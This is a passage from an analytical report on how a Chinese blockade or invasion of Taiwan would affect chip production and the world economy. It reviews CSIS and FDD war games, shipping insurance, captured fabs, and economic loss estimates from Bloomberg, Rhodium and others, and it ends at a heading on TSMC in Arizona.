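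Domino Theory's *How Long Taiwan Can Keep Its Lights On* reports a more hopeful estimate, that Taiwan could generate about a third of its normal electricity over a full year of blockade and could cut demand by 70%. It assumes that Taiwan meets its 2027 targets for renewables and gas storage. The total is close to that of CSIS, whose timetable would average about 28% over 52 weeks if its 17% level lasted for the rest of the year. The main difference is when Taiwan uses the fuel. A government that rationed severely from the first day could keep some fabs running for months, but it would have to cut power to most homes and offices while the fuel tanks were still nearly full.

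### What convoys achieved

Some ships got through in almost every game.

| What China does | Who opposes it | Merchant ships | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards ships | Taiwan, near its coast | 13% get through | Below 50% from week 9 |
| Boards ships | Taiwan's navy and air force | Almost no losses after week 3 | Low of 61%, normal by week 14 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan's navy and air force | About 40% destroyed | A third of demand by week 10 |
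| Submarines and mines | United States, around Taiwan | Very few losses | Normal from week 7 |
| Open attacks at sea | United States, around Taiwan | 11% of trips end in loss | Normal by week 13 |
| Attacks on Taiwan and US bases | United States, around Taiwan | 1,584 trips completed, 153 ships lost | Zero in week 5, then under 10% |
| Attacks on Taiwan and US bases | United States, also striking China | 5% of trips end in loss | Still below normal in week 20 |

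In the war games, Taiwan on its own could beat the Chinese coast guard but not the Chinese navy. Sending Taiwan American weapons without American forces made little difference. When the United States fought, convoys usually restored the fuel supply, but with heavy losses. In the game with open attacks at sea, the first convoy lost all five of its ships. The United States lost 25 warships and 206 aircraft over the 20 weeks, and China lost 684 fighters.

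Natural gas was the hardest fuel to deliver because it needs special tankers, and CSIS expected only two to sail under Taiwan's flag in 2028. In one game where China boarded ships, the Taiwan team bought more tankers and held seven back to sail together. China seized five on the way in and the other two on the way out. When Japan refused to take part, cargo had to come through Guam and Australia. Taiwan still received most of its ordinary imports but had much less electricity.

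Fuel was of little use once China bombed the power grid. CSIS assumed, based on the record in Ukraine and Iraq, that each ton of bombs removes 8.2 megawatts of capacity and that Taiwan can repair 1,738 megawatts a week. At those rates, China can cancel out all repairs with about 212 tons a week (1,738 ÷ 8.2), or some 60 half-ton warheads a day. If hardening the grid halves the damage from each ton and doubles the speed of repair, China needs four times as much. In the game where electricity had fallen to zero, hardening kept it at 47% or better. The size of that improvement depends directly on the assumptions, but hardening would still help unless they were badly wrong.

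None of these percentages measures chip output. According to Cancian, fabs can keep running only if they have priority for power and water, planes can carry the finished chips out, and civilian or military aircraft can bring in hazardous chemicals and gases. Convoys don't meet the last two conditions. An airlift might, since planes that bring in food and coal would have ample room to carry accelerators out. But CSIS found that keeping Taiwan's people alive by air would take about 860 flights a day and China's agreement not to shoot at them. Even then, the island might have only 20% of its normal electricity, which is too little for the fabs.

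### Inspections and insurance under a quarantine

FDD's *10 Takeaways From Simulated Attacks on Taiwan’s Energy Sector* (2025) describes "Energy Siege," a two-day exercise on pressure short of open force, held in July 2025 with Taiwan's Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology. The exercise had three rounds. Cyberattacks and paperwork gradually escalated into an undeclared energy quarantine and then a long, open one, and the last round explored what would happen if the United States and its allies did not intervene at once.

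Craig Singleton, who played China, could not "blow anything up", as he put it. He ordered safety inspections, spread disinformation and pressed Qatar to hold back gas. He argued that stopping one LNG cargo a week would seriously run down Taiwan's gas stock.

Singleton's example of losing one LNG cargo a week is less dangerous for chips than it sounds. Taiwan receives about one cargo a day, so it would lose a seventh of its supply. FDD puts Taiwan's stock at ten days of supply, enough to cover the gap for ten weeks. After that, Taiwan would be short of about 7% of its electricity. CSIS estimates that voluntary and compulsory savings, such as turning off signs and cutting air conditioning, would reduce demand by 9%. Taiwan also replaced a much larger loss from Qatar in 2026, though China would presumably pressure the replacement sellers too.

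Stopping nearly all of the gas would be far worse. The Taipei Times reported that FDD concluded this would halve the grid's capacity and force a choice between civilian services and companies such as TSMC.

China might achieve that without seizing many ships, because owners and insurers could stay away. The shipping experts CSIS consulted all said that commercial lines would obey Chinese notices to mariners. Almost all charters also have a clause that automatically ends insurance cover if permanent members of the UN Security Council go to war with each other.

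Short of war, insurers charge several times the expected loss. Cancian estimates that where 1% of ships are lost, insurance costs 3 to 4% of a ship's value, or $7.5 to $10 million a trip for a $250 million LNG tanker. With one arrival a day, insurance would cost roughly $2.7 to $3.7 billion a year, about the same as the rise in Taipower's fuel costs in 2026. Taiwan's government could afford that. At a loss rate of 25%, the premium would be 75 to 100% of the ship's value, and insurance would no longer make sense.

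Some ships might still sail to Taiwan during a conflict, judging by the Red Sea, where most container lines kept using Bab el-Mandeb in July 2026 after the Houthis narrowed their threats to Saudi-linked ships. But China has a much larger fleet than the Houthis, and a shipping line that defied China could lose access to Chinese ports.

Much also depends on whether Taiwan cooperates with Chinese inspections. In the boarding game, few ships got through because they tried to slip past the Chinese coast guard. If they had stopped for inspection, China could have let them continue a few days late. CSIS assumes that Taiwan resists, because accepting inspections would mean accepting China's authority over Taiwan's ports.

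A quarantine could also target chips directly. At the CSIS launch, Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, suggested that China could justify the quarantine by citing breaches of Chinese law on making or exporting chips. Inspectors might then hold back accelerators bound for American data centres while letting food and fuel through. China would have to control cargo flights as well as ships to enforce this.

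As long as the power stays on, a quarantine mainly delays chip deliveries. *If China Attacks Taiwan*, a German Marshall Fund report (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), describes a "minor conflict" between 2026 and 2030 in which China quarantines the main ports for several weeks. US warships escort merchant vessels in without incident, dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese personnel die, and both sides back down. Fabs could probably get through that with stored fuel and some rationing, and their customers would wait a few extra weeks for chips that had already been made.

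Teer, Ellison and de Ruijter (2024) are less confident in *The cost of conflict*, which presents three scenarios they wrote at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies for a committee of the Dutch parliament. In the mildest, China blockades Taiwan on and off for between four days and two weeks. Some fabs lose production, and they may suffer long-lasting damage if their energy supply fails. But Samsung's fab in Austin, one of the cases the researchers cite, was back to normal about six weeks after losing power. Losing power for a few days is expensive, but past cases do not suggest that it permanently ruins a fab.

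### Power, materials and flights under a blockade

In the second Hague storyline, a blockade of more than four weeks stops all chip exports. Teer and colleagues expect large production losses and lasting damage in Taiwan, as fabs lose energy and materials and the armed forces call up some fab engineers. South Korea and Japan could also lose output because they buy materials from China and Taiwan.

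Exports would stop first, and no more Korean memory would arrive for packaging. Fabs could keep making dies for a while, but the dies would pile up on the island.

If Taiwan slowly runs out of fuel, TSMC has at least ten days' warning before the power fails, but it has no such warning if missiles hit a power station. Ten days is too short to finish most wafers, but long enough to move them to a step where they can be stored safely and to shut down in an orderly way.

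After an orderly shutdown, the first accelerators could leave within days of the airspace reopening, because some would have been ready to ship when it closed. TSMC could package the stored dies next, once Korean memory arrived. If the shutdown ruined everything in process, customers might wait about eight months after the blockade ended. Restarting the machines might take a month, making new wafers three or four months, and turning the dies into finished accelerators another 16 weeks.

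Even an eight-month halt would be temporary, since the buildings and most of the machines would remain. The loss would become lasting if machines deteriorated without maintenance, engineers died or emigrated, or customers no longer dared to depend on Taiwan. The longest recorded power cut at a group of chip factories lasted about four days, so how a modern factory would restart after 20 weeks without power is largely guesswork.

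### Damage and departures in an invasion

The German Marshall Fund's "major war" scenario begins with missile strikes and a Chinese landing. After months of heavy fighting, China withdraws from the main island, having lost about 100,000 personnel. Taiwan loses 50,000 military personnel and 50,000 civilians, and the United States loses 5,000 military personnel and 1,000 civilians. Greitens and colleagues assumed this outcome to study its costs for China, so their work can't show who would win. Taiwan survives the war in this scenario, but many fabs could still be in ruins.

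The Hague invasion storyline, set in 2029, lasts more than 180 days. All chip production in Taiwan stops, and the damage is likely to be long-lasting or permanent. Fighting across the East and South China Seas also interrupts energy and material supplies to South Korea and Japan. For AI, this is worse than losing Taiwan alone, because South Korea makes most of the memory that accelerators need. If South Korean fabs also stopped, new packaging plants in Arizona would have little memory to package.

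A fab can be out of action for months without a direct hit. Renesas needed 14 weeks to recover from a small fire. A missile that broke open a clean room would spread dust and smoke over a wider area, and a nearby explosion could shake lithography machines out of alignment. Repairs might take months if the building and most machines survived. Otherwise, TSMC would need years to build a new fab, assuming it could still get the machines.

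Engineers are harder to replace, because much of their knowledge of how to adjust each process comes from years of practice. Some would join the defence of the island, as Teer and colleagues assume, and some would be killed. Others would leave if they could. TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan would be obvious places for them to go, and they could eventually help production there.

Foreign technicians would probably leave even earlier. The makers of lithography, etching and measuring machines keep staff near their largest customers to repair the machines and supply parts. Replacement parts that can arrive by plane the next day in peacetime could not arrive during an invasion. After a Chinese victory, the American, Dutch and Japanese governments would very likely forbid their companies to send them.

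### Whether China could run captured fabs

Neither the CSIS war games nor the German Marshall Fund's invasion scenario examines what would happen to a fab after China captured it. The CSIS games end without deciding whether Taiwan surrenders, and the invasion fails in the German Marshall Fund's scenario. The debate about captured fabs therefore relies mostly on knowledge of how fabs work.

In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate. The factories rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines TSMC uses to print its finest patterns, and Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used with them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable these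 machines remotely.

A shortage of parts for one kind of machine can hold back a whole fab. Suppose a fab has ten machines for one step, all fully used, and each month one breaks down and can't be repaired for lack of parts. After five months the fab can finish only half as many wafers, and after ten months none, even if the machines for every other step work perfectly.

China could slow this decline by taking parts from some machines to repair others. Shutting half of the captured fabs would give it a large stock of spares for the rest. It also has more practice than most countries at running foreign machines without full support. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made advanced chips for Huawei with older lithography machines despite years of US export controls. Some of SMIC's senior engineers came from TSMC, and many Taiwanese engineers have worked on the mainland.

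Taiwan's older fabs would be easier for China to run because they don't need extreme-ultraviolet machines, and Chinese companies already make similar chips and some of the equipment. China might therefore restart production of car and power-supply chips fairly soon while the most advanced AI chip lines stood idle.

The argument that captured fabs would be worthless also assumes an invasion. If a blockade forced Taiwan to accept Chinese control, the fabs might be undamaged and most of their engineers might still be in Taiwan. Foreign governments would have to choose whether to cut off the fabs or buy chips from a Taiwan that Beijing controlled. With so few alternatives for AI chips, some would want to keep the machines serviced, at least for a time. China would have a strong bargaining position, but it would need constant cooperation from the fabs' suppliers.

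China seems unlikely to make many leading-edge chips in captured fabs within the first year or two after a violent invasion. Over a decade, its output would depend mostly on how fast Chinese companies learned to build the machines they lack, and taking apart captured ones would help them. American AI companies would lose their supplier whether the fabs stood idle or made chips for Chinese customers.

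### Probabilities and real leaders

Two of the five free-play CSIS games reached the highest level of violence, and teams found or discussed a way out in two others. This does not mean that the chance of general war is 40%, because every game began with a blockade already under way and did not test whether China would start one. Five games are also too few to give a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample of real crises, two out of five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

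Players may not act like the leaders they represent. CSIS had no players from China and told participants to make the most effective move instead of guessing what a government would do. In Energy Siege, Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, played the American leadership. Montgomery said that if Pottinger had "played it straight", the United States would never have responded. The organisers then asked him to play more loosely, and a little differently from how Donald Trump might, and the American side began to respond. FDD found that China controlled the pace of escalation throughout, the Taipei Times reported, but that finding depends partly on how Pottinger interpreted his role.

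Greitens and colleagues conclude that a failed attack would be very damaging for China, but according to the report's introduction, Xi Jinping might still attack if he underestimates the damage or decides that doing nothing would be worse for him.

CSIS declared no winners because it could not know how much hardship either side would accept. When Taiwanese citizens played the Taiwan team, they refused to discuss any concessions to China. But those games covered five weeks at most, and the players did not have to live through the power outages themselves.

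## What economic models say a Taiwan conflict would cost

Economists use models of trade and production to estimate what the rest of the world would lose if Taiwan's fabs stopped running. Their estimates of the US loss from a blockade or war range from about 3% to 11% of GDP in the first year, compared with no conflict. Much of the disagreement is about how much factories elsewhere could still make if some of their chips stopped arriving.

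### The main estimates

Bloomberg Economics has published the most detailed figures. Its February 2026 report, republished by Insurance Journal, covers five scenarios: a US-China war over Taiwan, a blockade, heightened tensions, the status quo and a rapprochement. It estimates that a war would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global GDP. The United States would lose 6.6% of its GDP, China 11%, Japan 14.7%, South Korea 23% and Taiwan 40%. The Taiwan figure is an assumption based on other modern wars.

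A yearlong blockade without a war would cost the world 5.3% of GDP and the United States 3.2%. Heightened tensions, such as a collision at sea followed by new tariffs, would cost each 0.2%. Improved relations would slightly raise GDP in Taiwan, China and the United States.

The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* describes Bloomberg's earlier model of war and blockade, from January 2024. American losses were almost the same as in the newer version, at 6.7% in a war and 3.3% in a blockade. China's loss in a war was much larger, at 16.7%. Part of the difference is probably because the newer version assumes that China stops exporting its chips, which benefits its own factories.

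By June, Bloomberg Economics' estimate of what a war would cost the world had fallen to a little more than 8% of GDP, according to *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026). Germany would lose about 14%, roughly twice as much as the United States or China, which implies an American loss of about 7%. Leonard does not explain why the world figure fell.

The highest estimate for the United States is that losing access to Taiwan's chips would cut output by 11%, or $2.5 trillion. China's output would fall by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. These figures come from a report that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, commissioned from the consulting firm McKinsey in 2022. The report stayed confidential until February 2026, when the New York Times journalist Tripp Mickle described it in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long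 ignored*. Many of the biggest American technology companies have enough chips to last several months before their businesses would break down.

The association's estimate is more than three times Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade, although both assume the loss of Taiwanese chips. The report is confidential, so outside economists can't check how McKinsey calculated the 11% fall. The chip industry had a reason to stress the danger, because it was seeking about $50 billion in federal subsidies at the time. But its decision not to publish the report makes it less likely that the report was meant for lobbying.

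The Sydney-based Institute for Economics and Peace published a lower estimate in 2023 on its website, Vision of Humanity. It put the first-year cost of a blockade at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output. China and Taiwan would bear $1.6 trillion of that and the rest of the world $1.1 trillion. The institute expects Taiwan to lose almost 40% of its GDP, three times Bloomberg's figure, but its world total is about half of Bloomberg's, so it evidently expects the damage to spread less than Bloomberg does.

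A 2016 RAND Corporation study estimated that a severe yearlong war would cut US GDP by 5 to 10% and China's by 25 to 35%, according to the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* (2024). Bloomberg's estimate for the US falls within that range, but this is weak confirmation because RAND wrote before AI chips were important to the US economy.

| Estimate | Scenario | World GDP | US GDP | Source |
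|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2016 | Yearlong war | not given | −5 to −10% | Stimson Center |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, 2022 | No chips from Taiwan | not given | −11% | Mickle |
| Institute for Economics and Peace, 2023 | Blockade | −2.8% | not given | Vision of Humanity |
| Bloomberg Economics, January 2024 | War | −10.2% | −6.7% | The Day |
| Bloomberg Economics, January 2024 | Blockade | −5% | −3.3% | The Day |
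| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | War | −9.6% | −6.6% | Insurance Journal |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | Blockade | −5.3% | −3.2% | Insurance Journal |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | Heightened tensions | −0.2% | −0.2% | Insurance Journal |
| Bloomberg Economics, June 2026 | War | more than −8% | about −7% (implied) | Leonard |

### From missing chips to lost output

Bloomberg estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of its capacity for less advanced ones. In its war scenario, China also stops exporting, which removes another 32% of the less advanced chips. Further disruption to materials and packaging brings the shortfall outside China to 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for other products that need chips.

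Five industries buy chips directly: computers and electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, motor vehicles, and other transport equipment. Bloomberg assumes their output falls in line with the chip shortage, then uses input-output tables to estimate the effect on their suppliers.

An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry. Suppose a carmaker sells $100 million of cars. It spends $60 million on parts and adds $40 million of value in wages and profits. The parts makers spend $25 million on metal and add $35 million, and the metal producers add the last $25 million. If missing chips cut car production by a third, the carmaker's contribution to GDP falls by about $13 million. The parts and metal companies also lose orders, so the total loss to GDP is about $33 million.

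Real tables have thousands of such links, and many are circular, since carmakers buy metal and metal producers buy cars. Economists account for all the links at once with the equation x = (I − A)⁻¹f, where x is the total output required from each industry, f is what final customers buy from each industry, A lists what each industry needs from the others per dollar of its own output, and I is the identity matrix. To find how much output every other industry loses when car sales fall, they lower the car entry in f and recalculate x.

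Because of these links, Bloomberg's loss estimates are larger than the value added by the industries that use chips, which is almost $6 trillion, or 5.3% of the world total. Bloomberg estimates that world GDP would fall by more than 15% if a war stopped all of those industries. Roughly two thirds of that fall would come from losses at suppliers, lost trade and financial panic.

The choice of input-output method also affects the result. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) applies three methods to power cuts in the United States. In one comparison, the domestic loss could be as high as $12.4 billion, $14.1 billion or $16.8 billion, depending on the method. The highest figure is about a third above the lowest, but assumptions about substitution can change the result far more. The paper concludes that these models are more reliable for identifying which industries depend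 on one another than for estimating dollar totals.

### When a third of the chips are missing

Bloomberg treats chips as a "golden screw", a part that production can't continue without. It assumes a factory that loses a third of its chips also loses a third of its output, even if chips are a tiny part of its costs.

Many economic models instead assume that producers can adjust. They might redesign a product around an older chip, leave out a feature, or save scarce chips for their most valuable products. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means producers can't adjust at all. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when chips become 10% more expensive relative to other inputs, producers use about 5% fewer chips relative to those inputs.

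Suppose chips are 5% of an industry's inputs and a third of them vanish, while everything else remains available. In a constant-elasticity model with an elasticity of 0.5, the remaining output is

1 ÷ (0.05 ÷ x + 0.95),

where x is the share of chips that still arrive. With x at two thirds, this comes to 1 ÷ 1.025, or 97.6%. Output falls by 2.4%, compared with 33% if nothing can replace the missing chips.

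Bloomberg attributed 5.6% of world output in 2024 to chip-using industries. Multiplying each result by that share gives a loss of 1.9% of world output with no substitution and 0.14% with an elasticity of 0.5, before counting any effects on suppliers, trade or finance. The estimated loss from the same shortage therefore differs by a factor of almost 14 depending on the substitution assumption.

| Chips missing | Industry output lost, no substitution | Industry output lost, elasticity 0.5 | World output lost, no substitution | World output lost, elasticity 0.5 |
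|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 33% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.14% |
| 60% | 60% | 7% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 31% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The two assumptions give closer results as the shortage gets worse, because even a flexible industry needs some chips. Substitution therefore matters most in a partial shortage, such as the one Bloomberg expects for cars if only Taiwan's output is lost.

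Substitution also helps less in AI than in car manufacturing. A carmaker can leave out a heated seat, but a data centre has little to sell without accelerators. About 70% of the cost of an AI data centre goes to Nvidia, by Jensen Huang's figures. Using 0.7 instead of 0.05 in the formula gives a 26% fall in output when a third of the chips are missing, close to the 33% fall with no substitution.

For most other industries, zero is probably close to right in the first weeks and too pessimistic by the end of a year. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) treats sudden factory shutdowns, like those in the 2021 chip shortage, as happening before producers and markets have time to adjust. Over several months, though, a company can choose what to stop making. Suppose a phone maker loses a third of its chips, and its cheapest models use a third of its chips but bring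 in 15% of its sales. It can drop those models and lose 15% of its revenue instead of 33%.

Bloomberg's economists wrote in 2024 that "the band of uncertainty is wide", that other countries might increase production, and that manufacturers might find ways around missing parts. They also said the loss could be larger than their model estimated, because if Taiwan's chips were irreplaceable and spread across most products, a factory that lost only some of its chips might have to stop entirely. They therefore calculated the effect of stopping all chip-using production, which raised the world's loss in a war from 10.2% to 14%.

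### More expensive chips or no chips

Some official and policy models treat a disruption as a rise in prices rather than a shortage of parts, and they produce much smaller losses. Staff at the US International Trade Commission estimated in 2023 that a major disruption of trade with Taiwan would raise the price of logic chips for American producers by 59%. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, reported in 2025 that 44.2% of US logic chip imports are made in Taiwan and that American fabs could raise output by at most 5% in response. If logic chips are 5% of a manufacturer's costs, a 59% price rise adds about 3% to those costs, which would hurt manufacturers but would not close many factories.

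ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) estimates that a 50% tariff on imported chips would cost the United States 0.4% of GDP growth in the first year. Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade is eight times as large. A tariff makes chips more expensive, but buyers can still get as many as they can pay for. In a blockade, many of those chips would not exist, and higher prices would only determine who got the rest.

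Politics might also decide who gets the remaining chips. Leonard describes an exercise in which European officials considered what would happen if Taiwan's chip exports fell by half. They expected their economies to cope, until the delegates representing Taipei and Washington told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips because Taiwan depends on it for military support. If that happened, a partial cut would cost Europe more, and the United States less, than Bloomberg's method suggests. AI companies would be among the main beneficiaries because most of the largest are American. This would not apply in a full blockade, since Taiwan would have no chip exports to allocate.

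Stocks of chips could also reduce the loss. Bloomberg expects them to run out within weeks, whereas the Semiconductor Industry Association expected those of many large American companies to last several months. If every American factory had three months of chips, a yearlong blockade would stop nine months of the affected production instead of twelve, and Bloomberg's 3.2% loss would shrink to about 2.4%. A blockade of three months or less might cost little if Taiwan's fabs restarted quickly. But the association's estimate dates from 2022, and AI chips are scarce in 2026, so few companies are likely to have months' worth of unused accelerators.

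### Trade and financial panic

Lost chip supply is the largest part of Bloomberg's estimate. The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* gives figures for South Korea of 15.5% for semiconductors, 6% for trade and 1.5% for finance. The newspaper describes these as falls in three industries, but they add up to 23%, so they are evidently contributions to the total loss, with chips accounting for two thirds of it.

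Bloomberg assumes that a war would end all trade between the United States and China, and that American allies and China would put 50% tariffs on each other's goods. It also assumes that fighting would reduce port capacity in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. In its blockade scenario, the ports stay open and US-China tariffs rise by 50%. These trade restrictions are assumptions about how governments would behave, which can't be derived from input-output tables.

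In 2024, 33% of China's imports by value passed through the Taiwan Strait, including 58% of those that came by sea, according to a CSIS report described in Prokerala's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). China also uses the strait for domestic shipping, and moving goods from Guangzhou in the south to Tianjin in the north can cost three times as much by land as by sea.

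Bloomberg models financial panic as a jump in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing. The jump is five standard deviations in a war, similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine, and two in a blockade. Bloomberg then uses a statistical model of past data to estimate how much such a shock reduces output. Banks might also stop lending to companies that trade with China, either by choice or because governments forbid such loans. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, and Rhodium Group, a firm that studies China's economy, found in 2023 that severe G7 sanctions could disrupt more than $3 trillion in trade and financial flows.

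Adding the three channels could count the same loss twice. A carmaker that lacks chips for 30% of its cars and loses 20% of its export orders doesn't necessarily lose 50% of its output, because it might not have been able to build the cars for those orders anyway. Bloomberg therefore counts only the larger shock for each industry, in this case 30%. Some overlap may remain in the financial channel, since output fell in past financial panics partly because trade fell. But finance contributes only 1.5 of South Korea's 23 points, so this can't change the total much.

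### Dollars "at risk"

In 2022 Rhodium Group calculated in *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* that a blockade would put "well over two trillion dollars" of economic activity at risk. This widely quoted figure is not an estimate of lost GDP. Most of it is $1.6 trillion in annual revenue of companies that need Taiwanese chips. Rhodium Group assumed that the revenue at risk in each industry is proportional to the share of its chips that TSMC makes. For example, if an industry with $500 billion in sales gets 70% of its chips from TSMC, $350 billion is at risk.

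The rest is $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade and $270 billion of China's trade that could lose its financing. For Taiwan's other trade, Rhodium Group counted value added instead of full prices and left out electronics and cars to avoid counting them twice. The chip figure is still revenue, which includes what companies pay their suppliers. If missing chips stopped $100 million of car sales, all $100 million would count as revenue at risk, but the carmaker would lose only the $40 million of value added in the earlier example.

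Rhodium Group said that it did not "purport to estimate GDP losses". It also regarded its total as a minimum, because it left out sanctions, fighting and the effect on industries such as online retail and logistics that use electronic goods. The total could therefore be above or below the true loss of GDP.

Others soon dropped the distinction. According to investingLive's *US says conflict & a Chinese blockade of Taiwan trade would spark* (2022), the State Department shared the research with allies as an estimate of $2.5 trillion in economic losses. Fox Business later ran the headline *Blockade of Taiwan by China could cost world economy over $2 trillion*. The Stimson Center misread a different part of the research, claiming that Taiwan makes 35% of the world's cars and 70% of its smartphones. Rhodium Group had cited estimates that TSMC makes 35% of the world's automotive microcontrollers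 and 70% of its smartphone chipsets.

The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a study in which losing Taiwan's chip industry "could affect" up to $1.6 trillion, or about 8% of US GDP, though some of that activity could continue during a shortage. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a yearlong halt in Taiwan's chip production could cost electronics makers up to $500 billion, according to the Taipei Times. That figure is lost revenue in one industry, so it can't be compared directly with the $2.5 trillion fall in US output in the association's confidential report.

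Officials have described worse damage than the models estimate. In January 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a blockade or the destruction of Taiwan's chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse", Mickle reports. In September Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, said that a conflict could cost more than World War II, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026). In Bloomberg's model, a blockade would cause a severe recession, with a world loss similar to those of 2008–09 or the pandemic. A war would be considerably worse, but the model covers one year of a regional war without nuclear weapons, so it is little help in judging the comparison with World War II.

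### Old data and the AI boom

The 2024 model used OECD trade data from 2018, and the 2026 model used data from 2022. With the newer data, the share of world output from chip-using industries fell from 5.6% to 5.3%, and the estimated American loss barely changed. But both datasets predate most of the AI boom, so neither includes the large purchases of accelerators since 2022.

The models probably understate the loss of AI chips. Bloomberg assumes a blockade would cut advanced electronics by only 60%, because other countries have some cutting-edge capacity. But TSMC makes nearly all AI accelerators, so their loss would be much closer to 100%. The five chip-using industries in Bloomberg's model are all in manufacturing, so it does not directly count the growth that cloud computing and AI services would lose if new data centres stood empty.

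The effect on measured US GDP may be smaller than this suggests, because losing imported servers would reduce imports as well as investment. The direct loss would be mainly in construction, American chip design and services that companies had planned to sell using the new chips.

Falling share prices could be a bigger problem. In the 2024 report, TSMC's 20 largest customers had a combined market value of $7.4 trillion. By February 2026, its ten largest were worth $14 trillion. If those ten companies' shares lost half their value, and American households owned all of them and spent three cents less for each dollar they lost, spending would fall by $210 billion, or about 0.7% of a $31 trillion economy. Foreigners own many of these shares, which would reduce the effect on American spending, but lower share prices would also make it harder for AI companies to raise money.

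Bloomberg agrees that its US estimate could be too low for this reason. In its February report, it warns that a market crash and a slump in AI investment could add to the costs, and acknowledges that its model leaves out China's exports of critical minerals and magnets, which Beijing would probably ban in a war.

Bloomberg thinks a war of a few months is plausible but calculates the cost for a full year, to keep it comparable with its other studies. This could overstate the cost, because a shorter war would interrupt trade for less time. But if the war destroyed the fabs, the chip shortage would continue for years after the fighting ended, and a first-year estimate would miss most of the damage.

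### Taiwan compared with Hormuz

In April 2026, while the Strait of Hormuz was closed, the British think tank Chatham House published *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage*. It argues that a Taiwan crisis would be worse than the closure mainly because chips are harder to stockpile than oil and harder to replace. A company that changes its chip supplier may have to redesign software and have its product certified again. The paper cites Bloomberg's estimates that a blockade would cost about 5% of world GDP and a war nearly 10%, so its numbers depend on the golden-screw assumption.

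A model of shipping routes produces nearly the opposite ranking. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) simulates yearlong closures of twelve sea passages, modeling trade between 50 industries in 87 economies and allowing some substitution between inputs (an elasticity of 0.5). In the simulations, closing Hormuz costs 2.83% of world GDP, while closing the waters between mainland China, Taiwan and the Philippines costs 0.14%. Closing the Malacca and Korea straits as well raises that total to about 0.4%.

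The Taiwan figure is low partly because ships can sail around the island. Veetil and Vemmarath assume that the share of trade lost equals the detour's share of the longer voyage. If a detour adds 300 miles to a 10,000-mile voyage, they count about 3% of the cargo as lost. Ships have no way around Hormuz, so all of the cargo is exposed. Veetil and Vemmarath also leave out goods that travel by air, including Taiwan's chips.

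Their result therefore weakens Chatham House's comparison of the two straits as shipping lanes, but it doesn't refute what Chatham House says about a crisis that stops chip exports. If ships could no longer use the Taiwan Strait but the fabs kept working and planes kept flying, the damage would probably be much smaller than from a Hormuz closure.

In the same model, closing Bab el-Mandeb costs 0.26% of world GDP, nearly twice as much as closing the waters around Taiwan, because the detour around Africa is long. Closing Hormuz, Bab el-Mandeb and Suez together costs about 3%, only slightly more than closing Hormuz alone. The joint figure leaves out one of the main dangers of 2026 because the model does not reroute Saudi oil by pipeline to the Red Sea when Hormuz closes.

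The Hormuz estimate shows how models can overstate losses by leaving out stocks and other ways of coping. By July 2026 the IMF had cut its prewar forecast for world growth by only 0.1 percentage points, although oil later became more expensive than it had assumed. Veetil and Vemmarath say their figures aren't forecasts. They assume only a tenth of normal cargo gets through, whereas Hormuz carried about a quarter of its usual oil in the first five and a half months. They also leave out oil reserves, and estimate that counting the Saudi and Emirati pipelines would reduce the loss by up to half. Comparing the actual cost of the Hormuz disruption with Bloomberg's estimate for Taiwan makes a Taiwan conflict look worse than it should, because Bloomberg leaves out most of the ways companies would cope.

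Chatham House is right that there would be fewer ways to cope with a loss of chips than with a loss of oil. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and no comparable reserve exists for chips. A refinery can also switch to crude from another country much more easily than Nvidia can move a design to another foundry. But chips last for years, so a company that can't replace its computers can keep using the old ones for another year, while a truck stops the day it runs out of diesel.

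Chatham House's conclusion holds for a war between the United States and China even if the golden-screw assumption is too strict, because the two largest economies would stop trading with each other and some of Asia's busiest ports would be in a war zone. The conclusion is less certain for a yearlong blockade. Bloomberg's estimate of 5.3% for a blockade is nearly twice the 2.83% that Veetil and Vemmarath estimate for Hormuz, but the two would be about equal if companies could avoid a little under half of the blockade's cost. A quarantine of a few weeks that left the fabs running would probably cost the world less than the Hormuz closure did.

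## How fast chip production outside Taiwan can grow

The economic damage from losing Taiwan's chips depends partly on how many chips other places can make, and they can't add much production after a crisis begins. TSMC CEO C.C. Wei told investors in April 2026 that the company needs two to three years to build a fab and one to two more to reach full production. In a conflict during the next few years, extra supply would have to come from fabs that companies have already started building, and the most important of these for AI are in Arizona.

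### TSMC in Arizona

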